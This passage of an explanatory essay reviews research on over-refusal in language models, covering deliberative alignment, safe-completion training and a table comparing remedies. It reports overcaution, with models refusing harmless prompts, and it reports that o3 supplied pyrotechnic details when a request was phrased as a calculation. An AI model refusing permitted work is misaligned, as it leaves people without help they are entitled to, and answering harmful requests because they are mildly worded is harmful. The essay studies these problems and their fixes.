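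The Decoder reports that o1 did better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro in OpenAI's tests, which covered both harmful and acceptable requests. Those models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method. OpenAI also used deliberative alignment for o3, which still answered one request about a pyrotechnic material and refused a more explicit request for the same information. In the reasoning excerpts OpenAI published, o3 treated the first request as a technical calculation and referred to the policy only for the second. Training a model on a policy doesn't help much if the wording of a request determines whether the model refers to that policy.

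FalseReject, a 2025 training resource, applies structured reasoning specifically to over-refusal. It uses harmless prompts that a model can recognize as harmless only from context.

Written reasoning may also affect refusal less than it appears to. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested open reasoning models from four families. A probe on the model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning predicted whether it would eventually refuse, with an AUC between 0.84 and 0.95, while the first word itself predicted almost nothing.

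They then cut the reasoning off at different points and had the model write eight final answers from each. If q is the share of those answers that refuse, the remaining uncertainty is

uncertainty = 4q(1 − q)

This measure is 1 when refusal and compliance are equally likely and 0 when every answer goes the same way. Its average was already below 0.2 after the first 20% of the reasoning. Seven refusals out of eight would give 0.44, so the outcome must have been nearly settled for most prompts. The models wrote sentences that seemed to reverse the decision, but about 74% of these came when the outcome was already close to certain.

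Turning reasoning on left the usual response unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and prompt type. No model improved on both harmful and harmless prompts. Three became more willing to answer both kinds, and GPT-OSS-20B became less willing to answer either. Ri and colleagues also report that existing safety training for reasoning models mostly pushes them towards over-refusal.

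A model can interpret a whole request before it writes anything, so an early decision isn't necessarily shallow. In Reblitz-Richardson's experiment, inserting an argument into GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning made the model refuse harmless requests, so reasoning can affect the outcome. But models seem to use reasoning more to carry out an initial judgement than to correct it. If that judgement depends on cues, more reasoning of the same kind is unlikely to fix it.

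### Judging the answer instead of the request

The GPT-5 method mentioned earlier, which OpenAI calls safe-completion training, rewards an answer by multiplying its helpfulness and safety scores. With invented scores between 0 and 1, a complete but dangerous answer might score 1 × 0 = 0, a bare refusal 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a general answer without the dangerous details 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so refusing is no longer the only safe option. In principle, this should also make wording matter less, because the same dangerous answer loses the reward however innocent the prompt sounds.

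Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with refusal training in two otherwise matched models, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on harmless and malicious ones. Its safe answers were slightly more helpful on harmless and dual-use prompts. On malicious prompts, they scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, because the model offered warnings or alternatives instead of only refusing.

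Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other response more helpful in 30%. Unsafe responses from safe-completion models also tended to be less dangerous. On prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's, although those two models differ in more than their safety training.

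The study doesn't report a separate over-refusal rate. A bare refusal gets the lowest helpfulness score, so the small gain in helpfulness on harmless prompts suggests that over-refusal did not rise much, if at all. The study also doesn't systematically test the same request in different wordings. OpenAI gives only one example, in which GPT-5 declines to give the pyrotechnic details that o3 supplied.

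The user's phrasing still matters under this method, as OpenAI intends. Under its policy, the model should decline when someone states a clear intention to cause harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed. This is the right behaviour under the broader definition of meaning, which includes the user's purpose.

### Do the remedies pass both halves of the test?

A remedy that makes refusal depend on meaning should lower refusal on harmless prompts and keep it high on reworded harmful prompts. The table applies this standard. Each pair of numbers gives the result without the remedy, then with it.

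| Remedy | Harmless prompts (%) | Harmful prompts (%) | Reworded harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched examples, Llama 3 (Xue and colleagues) | OR-Bench hard prompts refused: 99.9, 59.2 | SORRY-Bench prompts not refused: 1.4, 8.0 | Not tested |
| Reasons only, Llama 3.1 (*Refuse without Refusal*) | XSTest questions answered: 39, 71 | AdvBench harmful compliance: 2, 2 | WildJailbreak harmful compliance: 19%, 17% |
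| DCR, Llama 3 (*Discern Truth from Falsehood*) | OR-Bench hard prompts answered: 59, 85 | Safe responses: 93, 91 | Not tested |
| Same-topic pairs, Qwen3 (López-Ávila and colleagues) | Harmless halves refused: 32.9, 4.2 | Harmful halves refused: 91.9, 87.7 | Harmful halves are paraphrases, but not especially mild ones |
| Safe completions, matched models (Yuan and colleagues) | Slightly more helpful; no refusal rate | Responses rated safe, all prompt types: 87, 90 | Safer on dual-use prompts; no matched rewordings |

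Training on reasons alone has the strongest record on both halves. WildJailbreak contains harmful requests disguised in ways that people have used against real systems, and dropping the refusal sentence didn't make Llama or Mistral more vulnerable to them. Most of these disguises add a story or a role, however, rather than asking for the same thing in plain words. Kim and Kim were also the only researchers here to attach refusal to a chosen word and measure the result. Xue and colleagues measured how far refusal spread to related harmless requests, but only before they applied their remedy.

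That missing test matters because some of these remedies could make models more dependent on alarming words. Xue and colleagues made their harmless examples by removing the openly harmful parts of harmful requests, so only those parts distinguish the requests to refuse from the requests to answer. A model could fit this data by refusing whenever those parts appear, and it would then answer a harmful request that leaves them out.

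Harmless prompts with alarming wording, like those in DCR and the López-Ávila study, exclude that simple rule, but not the rule of refusing only when a request is both harmful and alarmingly worded. A model following the second rule would do well on every benchmark of harmless prompts and on openly harmful prompts, but would still answer harmful requests in plain wording. To exclude this rule, a developer would also have to train on plainly worded harmful requests and hold some back for testing. Safe-completion training could have the same effect without labelled refusals, because it gives dangerous answers no reward however mild the request, but only if the training prompts include enough plainly worded harmful requests.
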